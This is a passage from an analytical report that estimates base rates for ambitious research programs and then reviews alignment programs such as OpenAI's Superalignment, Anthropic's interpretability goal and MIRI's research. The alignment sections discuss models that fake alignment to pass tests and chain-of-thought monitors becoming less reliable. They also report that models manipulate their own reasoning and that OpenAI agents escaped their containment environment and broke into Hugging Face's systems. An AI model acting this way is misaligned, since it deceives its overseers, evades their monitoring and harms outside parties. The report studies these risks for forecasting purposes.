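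Correcting for selection takes information about the losing proposals. In the example with ten identical teams, the winning estimate was 5.4 years, but the average of all ten estimates was 10, which was exactly right. When the teams really differ, the best forecast lies between the winning estimate and the average, and it gets closer to the average as the estimates get noisier. Kahneman and Tversky recommended the same adjustment for the editor's forecast of book sales. A funder who has thrown away the rejected proposals can't make this adjustment, but a new estimate from people who haven't seen the original would work almost as well.

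An overrun factor taken from past programs that won funding in similar competitions already reflects all three causes, so simply multiplying these corrections together would overstate the delay. Someone who doubles a program's planned duration because similar programs took twice as long, then adds years for selection, counts part of the delay twice. An extra correction makes sense if conditions have changed, for example if fifty teams now compete where five did before.

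Eliasson argues that the cause matters less than whether anyone can still change course when the estimate turns out to be wrong. A general correction can fix the total budget, but if it raises the estimates for all similar projects by the same percentage, the planner will still choose the same ones. He wants planners to investigate more projects than they intend to build and cancel those that turn out badly. The Swedish government could stop a project at any of three decision points before construction starts, but each new national plan usually drops only a few projects, and often none.

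## What base rate do the records support?

Someone who depends on a new program wants to know how often similar programs delivered, and how late. No complete register appears to exist of ambitious research programs, the dates they promised, and what happened afterwards. The Federation of American Scientists, which wants governments to start more such programs, acknowledges that there is little evidence about moonshots as a group.

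A few fields, including clinical trials, keep partial registers. The International Energy Agency, for example, keeps a database of projects to make hydrogen with renewable electricity. Odenweller and Ueckerdt compared successive editions of this database in *The green hydrogen ambition and implementation gap*. By 2021, companies had announced 4.3 gigawatts of new capacity for 2023, but only 0.3 gigawatts, or 7%, was running on time. Of the capacity announced by 2022 for the same year, 76% was late and 21% had disappeared from the database. Ueckerdt gives a newer on-time figure of 4% in *Hydrogen project evaluation*.

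These are construction projects, and many stalled because of high costs and a lack of customers, so they can't supply a base rate for research. But they show why a register is useful. Companies rarely announce that they have dropped a project, and only someone with the register's earlier editions would notice that it was missing.

### Which programs people remember

Without a register, people collect cases from memory. A spectacular miss makes a good story, so lists of broken promises look worse than the full record would. People also remember spectacular successes. The Federation of American Scientists names Apollo, the Manhattan Project and the Human Genome Project as the efforts most likely to come to mind, and all three succeeded.

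Programs that closed quietly are the most likely to be missing from the records. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* (Ioannidis, 2006) describes how this happens in biomedical research. Scientists like to refute a new and exciting claim, but nobody gains much by attacking an old one that outsiders have stopped caring about. Failed lines of research therefore tend to fade without anyone recording the failure.

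Suppose that out of 100 programs, 20 deliver on time, 30 deliver late and 50 close without delivering. Fifty years later, people remember ten of the on-time programs, six of the late ones and four of those that closed. Half of the programs they remember were on time, compared with a fifth of all programs. If they had remembered mainly the scandals, the on-time share would have been too low instead, so no standard correction will fix a list drawn from memory. Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing cases with a rule that ignores their outcomes.

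### What unfinished programs do to an average

Even a fair sample will include programs that are still running or have been abandoned. In an imaginary sample of ten, five programs delivered, at 0.9, 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 and 3.0 times the promised time. Three are still running, at 1.2, 2.5 and 4.0 times the promised time, and sponsors abandoned the other two at 0.3 and 0.8.

The five that delivered have a median of 1.5. That figure leaves out half of the programs, including one that has already taken four times as long as promised and still has nothing to show. Medical researchers face the same difficulty when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, and they handle it with a survival estimate called the Kaplan-Meier estimator. It works like this:

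1. Put the programs in order of time.
2. Each time one delivers, count the programs still under observation just before that moment, and work out what share of them did not deliver.
3. Multiply these shares together as you go. The running product estimates the share of all programs that have not yet delivered.
4. The median is the first time at which the product is 50% or less.

A program leaves the count when its known history ends. For example, the program still running at 1.2 counts at 0.9 and 1.0 but not at 1.5, because nobody knows whether it will have delivered by then. How to treat the two abandoned programs is a matter of judgement, so the table shows the estimate both ways.

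| Time of delivery | Under observation, if abandoned programs leave the count | Share undelivered | Under observation, if they stay in it | Share undelivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8 | 88% | 10 | 90% |
| 1.0 | 7 | 75% | 9 | 80% |
| 1.5 | 5 | 60% | 7 | 69% |
| 2.0 | 4 | 45% | 6 | 57% |
| 3.0 | 2 | 23% | 4 | 43% |

If programs are dropped from the count once abandoned, seven of the eight programs under observation at 0.9 did not deliver, or 88%. At 1.0, six of the remaining seven did not, so the share that had still not delivered was 7/8 × 6/7, or 75%. This share first falls below half at 2.0, which is therefore the median. The method assumes that abandoned programs would have done as well as the others if their sponsors had persisted. That is usually too optimistic, because sponsors tend to abandon programs that are going badly.

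If abandoned programs count as never delivering, they stay under observation forever, and the median overrun factor rises to 3.0. The same ten programs can therefore give a median of 1.5, 2.0 or 3.0, depending only on how one treats the programs that didn't finish.

Leaving out unfinished programs inflates the on-time share, as with the clinical trials. Two programs finished on time, which is 40% of the five that finished but 20% of all ten.

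The eleven famous promises in the earlier table give a similar result. If the permanent implant of 1982 counts as delivering the artificial heart, the median for promises eventually kept is 1.5. The survival estimate of the median is 1.7, or about 3 if the Human Brain Project counts as never delivering. Eleven cases are too few for a reliable figure, since reclassifying one of them nearly doubles the median.

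### Promising discoveries in medicine

Medicine has larger samples, and researchers chose the cases by what people had claimed at the time. Waters and Prasad (2021), in *How often do highly promising cancer biology discoveries translate into effective treatments?*, searched a medical database for cancer articles from 1999 to 2009 containing the words "highly promising", "groundbreaking", "landmark" or "breakthrough". They kept 88 articles on treatments or preventive measures that were still experimental, and checked in June 2020 whether doctors had adopted the treatments or measures.

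After a median of 15 years, doctors had adopted the discoveries claimed in 17 of the 88 articles, or 19%. Some articles made the same claim, and counting each claim once gives 12 of 70, or 17%. The 17 successes took a median of only 4.4 years. Studying only those successes would suggest that promising discoveries reach patients in four or five years, because it would leave out the more than 80% that had not reached patients after about 15.

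Even 19% is probably generous. Five of the 17 approvals came within a year of the article, so those articles described products that were nearly finished. Without them the share is 12 out of 83, or 14%. Waters and Prasad also matched claims to drugs loosely. Three articles on treating cancer with a type of immune cell counted as successes because regulators later approved one such treatment for prostate cancer. Of the 12 distinct approvals, trials had shown that five lengthened patients' lives, by a median of 2.8 months. (That measure is unfair to the vaccine against human papillomavirus, which prevents cancer instead of treating it.)

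An earlier study found even fewer successes. *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis, 2003) covers 101 articles that clearly promised a new treatment or preventive measure, published in six leading basic science journals from 1979 to 1983. By October 2002, 27 of the technologies had gone through a randomized trial, and 19 of those had at least one favourable result. Regulators had licensed five, and doctors used only one of them widely.

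The difference between 5% and 19% probably arises because Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues looked only at basic science, while Waters and Prasad included treatments that doctors had already tried in patients. In both studies, discoveries with industry involvement did much better. Among the cancer articles where Waters and Prasad could check the funding, 5 of the 11 with industry money led to adoption, compared with 6 of the other 59. Companies may have sped the work up, or they may have picked the discoveries closest to success.

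In the 2003 study, if nobody had published a human study of a technology within 10 to 12 years, researchers were unlikely to test it in people later. For discoveries like these, it makes more sense to count a program stalled that long as a failure than as an unknown.

None of the articles in these samples had to give a date, so the two studies show how often promises come true but not how late they are. Both studies also look at single discoveries, while a program can pursue several at once and needs only one to work.

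### Japan's forecasts of technology

A much larger sample comes from Japan, where the government has surveyed experts about every five years since 1971 on which technologies will arrive in the next thirty years. The surveys use the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questionnaire at least twice and see the group's answers in between, which tends to bring their opinions together. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) covers the first five surveys, which grew from 644 topics to 1,149. Expert panels later judged that about 70% of the topics had come true at least in part.

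"In part" covers a lot. Japan's Institute for Future Engineering, in *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011), gives the position roughly twenty years after each survey:

| Survey | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

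The fall in the first column doesn't mean that the experts got worse, because later surveys had more topics about scientific understanding and about technologies coming into general use. Panels often marked topics about general use as partly realised because they are hard to judge. Some topics also weren't due after twenty years. The share fully realised grows as a survey ages, but Yokoo found that the unrealised 30% or so doesn't shrink, and concluded that those topics were either out of reach for decades or no longer worth pursuing. In 2022 the institute checked 1,596 topics from the 1990s surveys and again found that about 70% had come true at least partly (*Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology*, 2023).

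The panels didn't compare predicted years with actual ones, because it was often hard to say exactly when a forecast had come true. Yokoo gives examples of errors in both directions. In every survey, experts have pushed back their forecast date for a method to stop cancers from spreading. In the sixth survey, they expected livestock to be cloned from body cells in 2015. Scientists announced Dolly, a sheep cloned this way, in February 1997, just after the experts had answered.

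The experts were also forecasting technology in general, not their own projects, so they had less reason to exaggerate. Their 30% failure rate is therefore a rough guide to how often technologies that experts consider achievable fail to appear within a few decades, but it doesn't measure how often a particular team succeeds.

### How long conjectures stay open

Mathematics has unusually clear outcomes, because a conjecture (a statement that mathematicians suspect is true but haven't proved) is either settled or open. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes a list of conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, which the research group AI Impacts compiled in 2014 and updated in 2020. The group used the same survival estimation method as in the example above and found a half-life of about 100 years, or 117 on the best-fitting curve. With a half-life of 117 years, an open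 conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in any given year.

Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, also started from Wikipedia and found dates for 144 conjectures, of which mathematicians had settled 60. A constant 1% chance of being settled each year fitted the data reasonably well, which implies a half-life of 69 years, though other patterns fitted about equally well. If the yearly chance is constant, a conjecture that has been open for a century has the same expected time left as one posed last year.

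An article in *New Scientist* used only solved problems, 18 of them, to estimate about a 50% chance that someone would settle the P versus NP problem by 2024. (The problem asks whether every question whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve.) In response, Hisano and Sornette included open problems as well and calculated a 41% chance.

That still looks too high. The figure matches the chance of settling a problem within 53 years, which is the time from 1971, when P versus NP was first stated, to 2024:

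$$1 - e^{-0.01 \times 53} \approx 41\%$$

But 41 of those years had passed without a solution by 2012. At the same rate, the chance of a solution in the remaining twelve was 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. The problem was still open in August 2026, according to Trefethen's *Reflections on the Millennium Problems* (2026).

Neither list is quite a sample fixed in advance, because mathematicians had already settled many of the conjectures when the Wikipedia pages were written. Bergal notes that we may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, which would make progress look too fast. Conjectures may also become famous because they are hard, which would have the opposite effect. Hisano and Sornette found signs that their list was missing many conjectures that took between a few years and a few decades to settle.

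The seven Millennium Prize Problems are a cleaner sample, because the Clay Mathematics Institute announced them together in 2000. At a rate of 0.6% to 1% a year, mathematicians should have settled one or two of them by August 2026, and Trefethen counted one. This fits the rate well, although seven problems are too few to test it.

The old rate may not last. *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (The Decoder) reports that in May 2026 OpenAI published a disproof of a geometry conjecture that had been open since 1946. More people are also attempting open problems. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that many of the people who became active in autumn 2025 on a website for Paul Erdős's problems were not professional mathematicians. When the amount of effort changes this quickly, a rate per year of work by the mathematicians of 1950 is a poor guide to the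 next decade.

### Davidson's reference class for AGI

In 2021, Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to build a base rate for the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, he asked how likely it was that someone would develop AGI by the end of 2036. He ignored how close AI systems seemed to be to AGI and used only the time and resources spent so far, the lack of success, and the record of comparable efforts.

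He began with a formula from the eighteenth-century mathematician Laplace. If something has failed in each of *n* years and we know nothing else about it, the formula gives a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) that it will succeed in the next year. After 64 years without AGI, that is 1 in 66, which adds up to about 20% over the following 16 years. But the same formula would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% within ten years, which is too high for a highly ambitious project.

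Davidson therefore replaced the initial 50% with a lower figure, 1/*N*, taken from similar efforts. In the simplest version of his method, the chance for the next year after *n* failed years is

$$\frac{1}{N + n}$$

If *N* is 300, the annual chance of success starts at 1 in 300 in 1956 and falls to 1 in 364 after 64 years without success. It falls slowly because someone who never expected quick success learns little when it doesn't come. The chance of success over the next 16 years is then about 4%.

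The estimate depends almost entirely on *N*. Davidson's preferred reference class was ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to develop. He counted a technology as feasible if a large proportion of experts think it will eventually be possible and a reasonable proportion think it may be possible within decades. A supplement, *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, lists successes such as the periodic table, antibiotics and the Moon landing. The listed successes took 78 years on average, which suggested an *N* between 50 and 100. Davidson took 50 as an optimistic figure and 300 as a conservative one. He chose 300 partly because AGI might be harder than anything on the list, and partly because the list left out failures, for which he cut the yearly chance to a third.

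The cut was a guess. Davidson wrote that he would ideally have gathered data on how often fields with ambitious goals succeed, but that he had "simply" argued they often do well. He called all his arguments for the starting figure "fairly weak". Many of his examples also weren't goals that a field had set. For instance, he counted the 148 years from the first commercial steam engine in 1712 to the point when steam supplied 80% of American power, though nobody in 1712 was aiming for that. The list records how long some great changes took, so it can't show how often people who aim for one achieve it.

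He thought conjectures had the best data of his four reference classes but were the least informative, because proving a theorem has little in common with building AGI. Other researchers also have to choose between cases with good records and cases that are similar to what they want to forecast.

A commenter on *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)* (2021) objected that Davidson might be counting the same evidence twice, which would make his estimate too low. We know that AGI is highly ambitious partly because 65 years of work haven't produced it, so it may be wrong to lower the starting probability because AGI is ambitious and then lower it again because of those 65 years. The early history of AI somewhat supports this objection, since several of the field's founders expected much faster progress.

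Davidson's estimate also rose when he measured effort by something other than years. Under his central assumptions, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4% if he counted each calendar year as one attempt, 8% if he counted researchers' work, and 15% if he counted computing power. His overall estimate was 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. He left out how capable AI systems were, so what they have achieved since 2021 doesn't change these figures. He presented them as a starting point to be revised with other evidence.

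### On time, late or never

These records are too different to average, but they do allow rough ranges for an ambitious research program that has publicly set a date.

| Outcome | Share of programs | How firm |
|---|---|---|
| Delivers on time | 10% to 30% | Fairly firm that it is well below half |
| Delivers late | 20% to 60% | Weak, because it is what remains after the other two |
| Never delivers | 20% to 60% | Weakest, and very different for different kinds of program |

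About 13% of the clinical trials in the investigators' survey finished on time, as did 27% of the finished trials in the registry. None of the ten Cold War weapons with usable dates did. Two or three of the eleven famous promises were kept on time, depending on which artificial heart one counts. Each source has its own bias, but the figures are similar, and the true share could exceed half only if the programs missing from these sources were very unusual.

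If one program in five is on time and between 20% and 60% never deliver, the remaining 20% to 60% deliver late. The evidence on how late they are is better than the evidence on how many are late. The weapons took 1.5 times as long as predicted on average, the detection of gravitational waves took 1.8 times as long, and fusion ignition at NIF took 2.8 times as long. A late program that succeeds will therefore probably take 1.5 to 3 times as long as predicted. This estimate is moderately firm for engineering and weaker for basic research, where few programs have both a clear starting date and a clear finish.

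The share of efforts that never succeed varies across the records. NASA cancelled or lost about 10% of its major projects, most of which were familiar kinds of spacecraft. Around 30% of the topics in Japan's surveys hadn't come true even in part, about 40% of the curriculum teams in Kahneman's story gave up, and companies typically spent over half of their development budgets on projects that failed. NIF succeeded ten years after its deadline, so in practice "never" has to mean "not within any period that matters to the person asking".

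The medical discoveries failed far more often, at 80% to 95%, but a program doesn't have to rely on a single discovery. If it pursues ten independent ones, each with a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. If all ten depend on the same idea, they fail together when that idea is wrong, and the chance stays near 10%. A program that already has a working method when it sets its target date, as smallpox eradication did with its vaccine, probably belongs near the bottom of the range for never delivering. One that is still looking for a method belongs near the top of the range or above it.

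## What have alignment programs promised and delivered?

In July 2023 OpenAI said it would solve the alignment of superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than people, within four years. It wrote in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that its existing techniques would not work on such systems and that it needed "new scientific and technical breakthroughs". The program resembled the Alzheimer's plan more than smallpox eradication because it set a date before it had a method. Its success is also harder to judge because people disagree about what solving alignment would mean.

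### What would count as solving alignment?

The easiest version of alignment to achieve is a model that behaves well in tests. Good test behavior isn't enough to justify trust, because a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims will also behave well while it thinks they are watching. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's program, told the podcaster Rob Wiblin in August 2023 that the team's job was fundamentally to tell such a model apart from one that does share those aims.

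Suppose that one new model in ten is pretending. Honest models always pass a certain test, and pretenders pass it 95% of the time. If a model passes, the chance that it is pretending is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.95}{0.1 \times 0.95 + 0.9 \times 1} \approx 9.5\%$$

The developers have learned almost nothing. A test that caught half of the pretenders would lower the chance to about 5.3%. Leike hoped to build such tests, for example by looking inside the model for signs of deception. He warned against training models to pass them, because a model could learn to beat the test.

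A stricter standard requires the model to keep behaving well in situations that nobody tested. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, distinguishes goal alignment, where an AI tries to do what people ask, from value alignment, where it also acts on good principles when its instructions conflict or its surroundings are unfamiliar. *Giving AIs safe motivations* describes the similar aim of preventing an AI from going rogue even when it could succeed.

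OpenAI's own standard in 2023 was stricter still. According to a footnote in the announcement, OpenAI would also have to use evidence and arguments to convince other machine learning and safety researchers that it had succeeded. Even a trustworthy superintelligence would not count as a solution if nobody could show that it was trustworthy, because a company deciding whether to release a system can act only on what it knows. Leike said he worried less about systems not being aligned enough than about nobody knowing how aligned they were.

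### Four years and a fifth of the computing power

OpenAI put Leike and its co-founder Ilya Sutskever in charge of a new Superalignment team. They planned to align superintelligence indirectly, by building an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, checking that they could trust it, and running many copies of it to work on aligning more capable systems.

In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike said that the Superalignment team would hand over its work to AI one type of task at a time, and that it would have to automate 99% or 99.9% of the tasks to get the full benefit. This is because if people still do one task in ten, the same staff can support only about ten times as much research, however fast the AI works, compared with a thousand times as much if they do one in a thousand.

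The team planned to use AI assistants to help train systems on work that people struggle to judge, an approach called scalable oversight. For instance, one model writes code and a second points out a possible bug, which a person can check much more easily than find unaided. Leike also had a way to measure whether the assistant reported the problems it could detect. Researchers plant a flaw in a piece of work, then compare how often a model can tell the flawed version from the original with how often it mentions the flaw in a critique. If it can tell them apart 90% of the time but mentions the flaw only 60% of the time, it is failing to report many problems that it can detect.

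Leike gave Filan a schedule for all this, which is more than most of the programs in earlier sections offered.

| Stage | Planned for | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Know which techniques could align an automated alignment researcher | Mid-2025 | OpenAI closed the team in May 2024 |
| Mostly finish the automated alignment researcher | Mid-2026 | OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 |
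| Solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence | Mid-2027 | Not yet due |

OpenAI says that an automated AI researcher could also do alignment research. If OpenAI meets the March 2028 date with a system good enough to do that research, the second stage will have taken 56 months instead of 36, or about 1.6 times as long.

OpenAI hedged the promise. It called the goal "incredibly ambitious", said success wasn't guaranteed, and hoped its findings would help others plan if it didn't become very confident in its solutions. Leike told Filan that the team would have to tell the public if it fell short. He told Wiblin that the approach was "pretty likely going to work", but he gave no probability of meeting the date. He had chosen four years as a compromise between how soon the solution might be needed and how soon the team could plausibly deliver it. The date was therefore a target,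 though Leike clearly thought the team could meet it.

He also described the goal in two ways. He spoke to Filan of aligning a system vastly smarter than people, but with Wiblin he emphasised the "much more modest" aim of aligning one about as smart as the best human alignment researchers. If the team had achieved only the modest aim by July 2027, it would have met the goal he described to Wiblin but not the one he described to Filan.

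The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised OpenAI's commitment in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* but doubted the plan. He argued that a system able to do alignment research would already be generally intelligent, so OpenAI would face much of the danger at the first step. If each system then aligned its successor, small errors could build up along the chain. He was relaxed about the four-year deadline, suggesting that an ambitious goal might get the work done in six years instead of seven. That is a fair defence of the deadline as a target, provided nobody else's plans depend on its being met.

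### What happened to the computing power?

OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", spread over four years. Leike told Wiblin that this meant 20% of everything OpenAI then had access to or had ordered, and that it was for the problem as a whole, not necessarily for his team. The amount was very large in 2023, but it was fixed, so if OpenAI's total had tripled every year, it would have fallen to about 7% of the total after one year and less than 1% after three.

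The team never received anything close to 20%, according to six people familiar with its work who spoke to Kahn for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024). They said OpenAI's leaders routinely rejected the team's requests for more computing power. One said nobody had ever explained how to count the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% in each. It could also have meant 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the total in the final year, in which case OpenAI could have given the team very little until mid-2026 without breaking its promise.

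These sources were anonymous, and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. But Leike said publicly when he resigned in May 2024 that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever left the same week. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other jobs in the company. The team had published some research, including a December 2023 paper in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source told Kahn that the lack of compute had blocked its more ambitious ideas.

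Superalignment should be scored as abandoned, because the team lasted only about ten of its promised 48 months. The program hasn't missed its deadline, which is July 2027, and other people at OpenAI could in theory still reach the goal by then. In the survival estimate described earlier, the program can either be dropped from the count at 0.2 of its promised time or be kept in as one that never delivers.

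If a team with the promised resources had worked until 2027 and failed, we would have learned something about how hard alignment is and how far Leike had misjudged it. We learn very little about either from ten months of work without those resources, but we do learn that a company can stop supporting its alignment program long before the deadline, even after announcing it as essential.

As with fusion, anyone relying on the result had to multiply the chance that the approach would work with full support by the chance that the support would last. Leike was well placed to judge whether the approach would work, but continued support depended on people above him.

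### Reading a model's mind by 2027

Anthropic's best-known dated goal in alignment concerns interpretability, the study of how models work on the inside. In April 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027* (Gülen, 2025) reported that he set the company the goal of reliably detecting most problems in AI models by 2027. Anthropic has less than a month left if "by 2027" means before the year begins, or almost thirteen months if it means before the year ends.

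Amodei also appears to have forecast a much later date than the target. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* cites his projection that reliably understanding the inside of models could take five to ten years, or until 2030 to 2035. Understanding a model is not quite the same as detecting most of its problems. But if they take about equally long, his forecast implies that Anthropic will need two to four times as long as its target allows, even with the later deadline. So 2027 was a target rather than the date when Amodei expected the problem to be solved.

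The goal will be hard to score because "most" implies a total that nobody knows. Suppose researchers plant ten problems in a model and their tools find eight, which looks like most of them. If the model also has twenty problems that arose by accident in training, and the tools find five of those, the true score is 13 out of 30. The researchers wouldn't know this, because they wouldn't know about the fifteen accidental problems that the tools missed.

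Some researchers doubt that interpretability can provide the necessary reliability. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* criticises the common argument, made in Amodei's essay and elsewhere, that interpretability is a realistic way to get highly reliable safeguards. Its author once held that view. In 2023 Leike thought it would be crazy not to study the inside of models, since researchers can measure every artificial neuron exactly, but he also thought that alignment might be solvable without interpretability and that interpretability alone wouldn't solve it.

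### A program that reported its own failure

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on alignment for much longer than most, began a new line of research in 2017. It wanted to find a different foundation for AI that would make systems easier to align than those trained with today's machine learning methods. MIRI said in its *2018 Update* (2018) that it would keep most of this work private by default. In December 2019, it reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results.

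A year later the program was over in its original form. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, wrote in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that it had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He didn't know whether the cause was how MIRI had carried out the work, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. Some staff stayed on to try to rescue the program.

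MIRI does not seem to have promised a result by a particular date, so this program has no overrun factor. It counts as one that didn't deliver. Soares cited the slow pace of the work as one reason for stopping, because he thought the field was "working under a deadline" set by the arrival of general AI. In most sciences, an idea can need thirty years and still be promising, but Soares thought an alignment idea that moved too slowly was worth dropping for one more likely to be ready in time.

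MIRI also forecast its own progress each year and then graded the results, which is rare among research programs. It used a scale from 1 (limited progress) to 5 (sizable progress). MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) gives the figures.

| Research area | 2015: forecast, result | 2016: forecast, result | 2017: forecast, result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about unproved mathematics and about a world that contains the reasoner | 3, 5 | 5, 5 | 2, 2 |
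| Decision theory | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Trusting a smarter successor | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 1, 4 |
| Tolerating errors in an AI's design | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Specifying what an AI should value | 1, 1 | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |

Of the 15 results, eight matched the forecast, four beat it and three fell short. The average forecast was 2.4 and the average result 2.7, so by its own grades MIRI was slightly too cautious. There are good reasons to discount this record, which would otherwise make MIRI one of the best forecasters in this report. Soares made the forecasts and helped to grade them. MIRI (2016) described his forecasts for 2015 and 2016 as personal, and he planned to start publishing them early in the year only from 2017.

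The grades left out research that MIRI didn't expect to publish soon. That rule would have excluded most of the work that began in 2017, so the grades barely cover the program that failed. The clinical trial records had a similar gap when they counted only finished trials.

Open Philanthropy consulted its technical advisers and commissioned reviews from eight academics to assess five of the results MIRI considered its best from 2015 and 2016. It concluded that MIRI had made "relatively limited progress" on its main research agenda. MIRI had given itself the top grade in one of its five areas in both years. The two judgements use different scales, and the reviewers may have undervalued an unfamiliar kind of work. Still, the gap is a reason to be cautious about progress reports in a field where experts can't agree on what counts as progress.

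In both 2015 and 2016, MIRI expected modest progress on tolerating errors and made only limited progress. MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017) partly attributes the shortfall to the early state of the work. It also reports that the researchers did less research than planned in the second half of 2016, partly because writing up new results and proposals took so much time, a problem similar to the one Buehler's students had.

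### Better behaved but harder to check

Three years into OpenAI's original four-year timeline, the people closest to the work say that alignment isn't solved. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to aligned AI that fully drives its own improvement. Fortune (2026) noted that many safety experts fear alignment won't keep up if AI research speeds up in this way, and OpenAI says it can't assume that alignment will. The same week, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and was a researcher at MIRI when its program failed, wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He added that it was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

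Companies have reasons to reassure their customers, so such admissions deserve some weight, though warning about a product's dangers also advertises its power. But Pachocki's essay gives technical reasons that don't depend on anyone's motives.

Pachocki describes two main ways to train a model to behave well. The first is to reward good behaviour while the model learns to achieve goals. This works well on average but depends on the situations that training covers. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pachocki writes that the agents followed a rule against manipulating people but did other things that clearly went against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them. The second way is to build on the good examples in the text a model learns from. If developers then train that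 model hard enough on difficult objectives, it can learn to bend its good principles to fit the goal.

Pachocki also says that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that month, is significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, thanks to advances the company had been working on for a long time. Yet OpenAI's main way of checking its models is becoming less reliable. Researchers look for signs of bad intent in the reasoning that the models write out before they answer. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish this reasoning, so that the models have no direct incentive to hide anything in it.

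This worked best when the reasoning was separate from everything else. Models now mix it with messages to people and other AI systems, which OpenAI does have to supervise. They have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can solve harder problems without writing any reasoning down. Pachocki thinks researchers may be able to fix these problems, partly with monitors that read the model's internal activity, but OpenAI is still developing those monitors.

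Better behaviour and weaker checks can leave developers with less reason for trust than before. Return to the example in which 10% of models are pretending and a test catches half of them. Suppose better training cuts the share of pretenders to 7%, but the test now catches only a fifth of them. The chance that a model which passes is pretending goes up slightly, from 5.3% to

$$\frac{0.07 \times 0.8}{0.07 \times 0.8 + 0.93} \approx 5.7\%$$

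The new models are better on average, but their developers have slightly less reason to trust any one that passes. Alignment has advanced if the standard is good behaviour, but it has gone slightly backwards by the standard OpenAI set itself in 2023. Although the numbers are invented, Pachocki seems to have a similar problem in mind when he writes that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep developing AI at full speed for much longer.

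### The case for optimism

Leike argued in his 2023 interviews that alignment was a practical problem that researchers could solve, and parts of his argument have held up. Researchers had once expected advanced AI to come from systems trained on games, which would learn little about human values. Language models learn a great deal about human values from text, so developers don't have to teach those values from scratch. Early alignment methods had also worked better than he expected. He recalled thinking that one of his first projects on learning from human preferences probably wouldn't work well in the time available, but it did. In another experiment, critiques written by an AI model helped people find 50% more flaws in summaries.

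Leike also proposed a practical test of whether each new model could be made better aligned than the last. If Pachocki is right about Astra, OpenAI has passed this test at least once. Mowshowitz had objected that success with the next model might show nothing about superintelligence, and Leike agreed that such measurements wouldn't be enough.

Paul Christiano, another leading alignment researcher, agreed with most of Leike's high-level points but thought his list of reasons was lopsided. It included successes that Christiano would have strongly expected anyway and left out things that hadn't worked well yet. The students in Buehler's experiment similarly thought about how to finish their work and hardly mentioned what might delay it.

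Much of Leike's plan also depends on his claim that judging alignment research is easier than doing it, as it is easier to choose a good smartphone than to build one. This is probably true of most research tasks. Mowshowitz replied that an average is the wrong measure, because if judging is easy 90% of the time and hard the other 10%, a deceptive system is most likely to cause trouble in the 10%. Researchers can test this directly with Leike's planted flaws if they plant some that they would struggle to find themselves.

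## How likely is alignment to come before dangerous capabilities?

A plan that relies on alignment research needs alignment to come before dangerous capabilities. Alignment research can finish five years late without harm if dangerous capabilities are six years late, but finishing on time doesn't help if they arrive a year early. The plan therefore depends on two uncertain times, both counted in years from today. T_A is the time until alignment is good enough for people to trust a system with dangerous capabilities, and T_C is the time until such a system exists.

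### The chance that alignment comes first

A simple model treats both times as lognormal, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. This suits research because a time can't be negative and because delays tend to multiply. A four-year program can take twelve years, but it can't finish eight years early. The chance that alignment comes first is then

$$P(T_A < T_C) = \Phi\left(\frac{\ln m_C - \ln m_A}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_C^2 - 2\rho s_A s_C}}\right)$$

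- *m_A* and *m_C* are the medians, the times by which alignment and dangerous capabilities each have a 50% chance of arriving.
- ln is the natural logarithm, which turns ratios into differences. Only the ratio of the medians matters, so 6 years against 4 gives the same answer as 30 against 20.
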